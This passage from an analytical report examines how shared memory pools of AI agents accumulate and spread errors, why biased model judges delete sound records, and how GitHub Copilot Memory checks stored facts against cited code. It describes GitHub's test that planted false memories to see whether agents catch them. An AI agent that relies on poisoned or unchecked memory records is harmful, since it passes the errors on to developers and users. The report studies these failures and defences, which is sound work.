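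The runs with a model judge are a better test because those memories held many wrong answers, and there the rule failed for two of the three agents. The network agent lost 7.6 points. Its memory ended up slightly larger than without deletion, at 1,115 records against 1,083, so the judge must have approved more answers. The judge approved at least 1,015 of the 1,200 answers, up from 983, even though the number of right answers fell from 728 to 637.

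### How a biased judge deletes the wrong records

Take the treaty whose year a judge has learned wrongly. Suppose agents answer correctly 80% of the time when their example has the right year and 20% of the time when it has the wrong one. A well-informed judge might approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The sound record then averages

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

and the bad one averages 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the bad record. A judge that believes the wrong year might approve 20% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The averages become 0.34 for the sound record and 0.76 for the bad one, and the same rule removes the sound record.

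A biased gate at the point of storage keeps new corrections out. Biased deletion is worse because it also destroys sound records that were in the pool from the start. Lowering a suspect record's grade, as LUCID does, is easier to undo than deleting it.

Even an accurate judge will delete some good records by chance. A record that leads to success 60% of the time has a 32% chance of succeeding in no more than two of its first five uses, which would get it deleted at a threshold of 0.5. A longer trial would delete fewer good records, but it would also give bad records more time to spread.

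Deletion can also fail because bad records are copied before they can be removed. Suppose each use of a bad record has an 80% chance of producing another bad record. By its fifth use, the earliest point at which the rule can remove it, it has produced four on average. Each of those must also be used five times before the rule can remove it. If a gate admits a fraction s of the copies, each bad record adds an average of 4s new ones to memory, and its line of descendants is certain to die out only if s is at most a quarter. The gates that Liu and Zhao tested admitted at least 59% of unsupported records. At that rate, a system would have to delete a bad record and all its descendants together, which requires the same ancestry labels as FPA.

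The rule of deleting unused records doesn't remove popular mistakes, because agents keep using them. It could even help preserve them by deleting their corrections. In MEchoBench, copies of the old claim kept the correction out of the retrieved list for at least about a fifth of the questions. A system that deletes whatever agents don't retrieve would eventually delete those corrections.

### What regular replacement can do

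Deletion can still speed up dilution, even if it picks records blindly. Consider again the pool of 100 records, 75 of them biased, where each agent copies one record at random and inherits its bias with probability a. Now let each new record replace a random old one, so that the pool stays at N = 100. After t tasks, the expected biased share is about

x = x₀ e^(−(1 − a)t/N).

At a = 0.8, the share halves after about 350 tasks. Without deletion, halving it took 3,100 new records, because every old record stayed in the pool and could still be retrieved.

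However, if 5% of answers carry fresh bias, the biased share still approaches 25%, as in the growing pool, and replacement only gets it there sooner. With perfect copying, replacement makes the outcome more extreme. A growing pool settles at some mixture, but a pool of fixed size eventually becomes all biased or all clean. If 75 of its 100 seeds are biased, it has a 75% chance of becoming all biased. Population geneticists call this the Moran process.

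Choosing which records to replace should work better than replacing them at random if the evaluator is sound. Xiong and colleagues capped the hospital agent's memory at its original size of 100 records and removed the record with the lowest average usefulness whenever the memory exceeded that limit. The agent still did better than it had with only the original 100 records. So a pool can improve without growing, at least when someone can tell good answers from bad ones.

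### Checking a record at the moment of use

GitHub's Copilot avoids much of the judging problem by checking stored claims against code. Its agents, including ones that write code, review it and work in the command line, share a memory for each repository. GitHub released this memory as a public preview in January 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

An agent stores a fact with a reason and citations to the lines of code that support it. In GitHub's example, the review agent sees a developer update a version number in three files at once. It stores the fact that the version numbers must match and cites a line in each file. Another agent is instructed to read those lines before relying on this fact. If the lines contradict the stored fact or no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version. If they support the fact and it proves useful, the agent should store it again with a new date.

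GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicates and resolve conflicts, but decided against it because of the cost and complexity. Agents would also still have had to check records when using them, because code changes constantly and a fact can be true in one branch and false in another.

To test the design, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that in every case the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and corrected the records. It did not publish the number of cases, the failure rates or the names of the models, so the claim is hard to weigh. If there were ten cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. With 300 cases, it would probably be below 1%.

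The planted memories were also fairly easy to catch, since a citation to a missing line fails the check immediately. Agents making ordinary mistakes are more likely to cite real code and misread it. A memory can also describe the code accurately and still spread a bad habit. For example, if half of a project handles errors badly, a memory recommending that style will pass the check.

Over time, agents can create the evidence that supports their memory. Suppose an agent wrongly records that a project stores all times in local time. Other agents follow the record and write code that does so, and developers merge it. The next agent to check the record then finds plenty of code that agrees with it. This code is outside the memory pool, but it is only partly independent of the record, and that independence depends on a person reading the changes before merging them.

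GitHub's other results measure the effect of the whole memory feature. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% positive without it. In a test with many memories from abandoned work, memory raised the review agent's precision by 3% and its recall by 4%. None of these tests compared memory with and without the citation check, so the check's own contribution is unknown. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) describes the check as ensuring that agents never use stale or inaccurate context. That claim is too strong, because the check depends on a model following instructions and reading code correctly.

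Copilot also deletes any record that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub, and the 28-day period may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the record. This is better than counting retrievals, because a false record that is often retrieved should fail the check and expire. The January version also gave agents the most recent records for a repository rather than the most similar ones, so a correction didn't have to outrank older copies by similarity. But agents renew records by storing them again, so a frequently renewed mistake would stay among the most recent as long as it kept passing the check.

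Repository owners can also review and delete stored facts. GitHub added a switch that stops agents from reading or storing facts for a repository (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). The switch leaves existing facts in place, so an owner who suspects they are bad has to delete them as well. Copilot Memory was still in public preview in June 2026, and in August GitHub (2026) extended it to agent chat sessions in JetBrains programming tools.

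### Where there is nothing to look up

The check works for code because the repository is up to date, the agents can read it, and it can settle most questions about the code. Finding a useful fact in a large project may take a long search, while confirming it requires reading only a few lines. Copilot's memory also stores users' preferences, sometimes with a quotation from the user, but no code can confirm that a preference still holds. For preferences, GitHub's documentation says only that Copilot "uses its best judgment", which again leaves the decision to a model.

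Most of the records in Gao and Zhang's pools are closer to preferences than to code. Only the traveller can report whether they would enjoy a planned trip, for example, but an agent could check some of the plan's claims. It could compare the total cost with the budget, look up opening hours, and work out whether the traveller can get from one stop to the next in time. If a record stored these claims separately, each with its source, an agent could recheck the ones that change before reusing the plan.

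For poems, a program can count lines and syllables and test rhymes against a pronouncing dictionary. These checks would have caught the prose answer about the clock that entered the poetry pool, but not a dull limerick or a pool in which every limerick reuses the same mirror. For those problems, the nearest substitute for a citation may be to have an agent answer some requests without any records, then let people choose between that answer and one written with records, without knowing which is which. If people consistently prefer the answers written without a certain record, that record is a candidate for removal. The comparison takes people's time, but it doesn't rely on a judge that shares the agents' preferences. The answers written without the pool can also be stored as new records that haven't inherited its faults.

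To find slant, the system would have to compare the whole collection with a collection from outside the pool, for instance by average record length or by how often the same images recur. It could then rewrite the stored records, as Liu did, or limit how many records of one kind an agent retrieves. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods in a shared pool that starts out biased.
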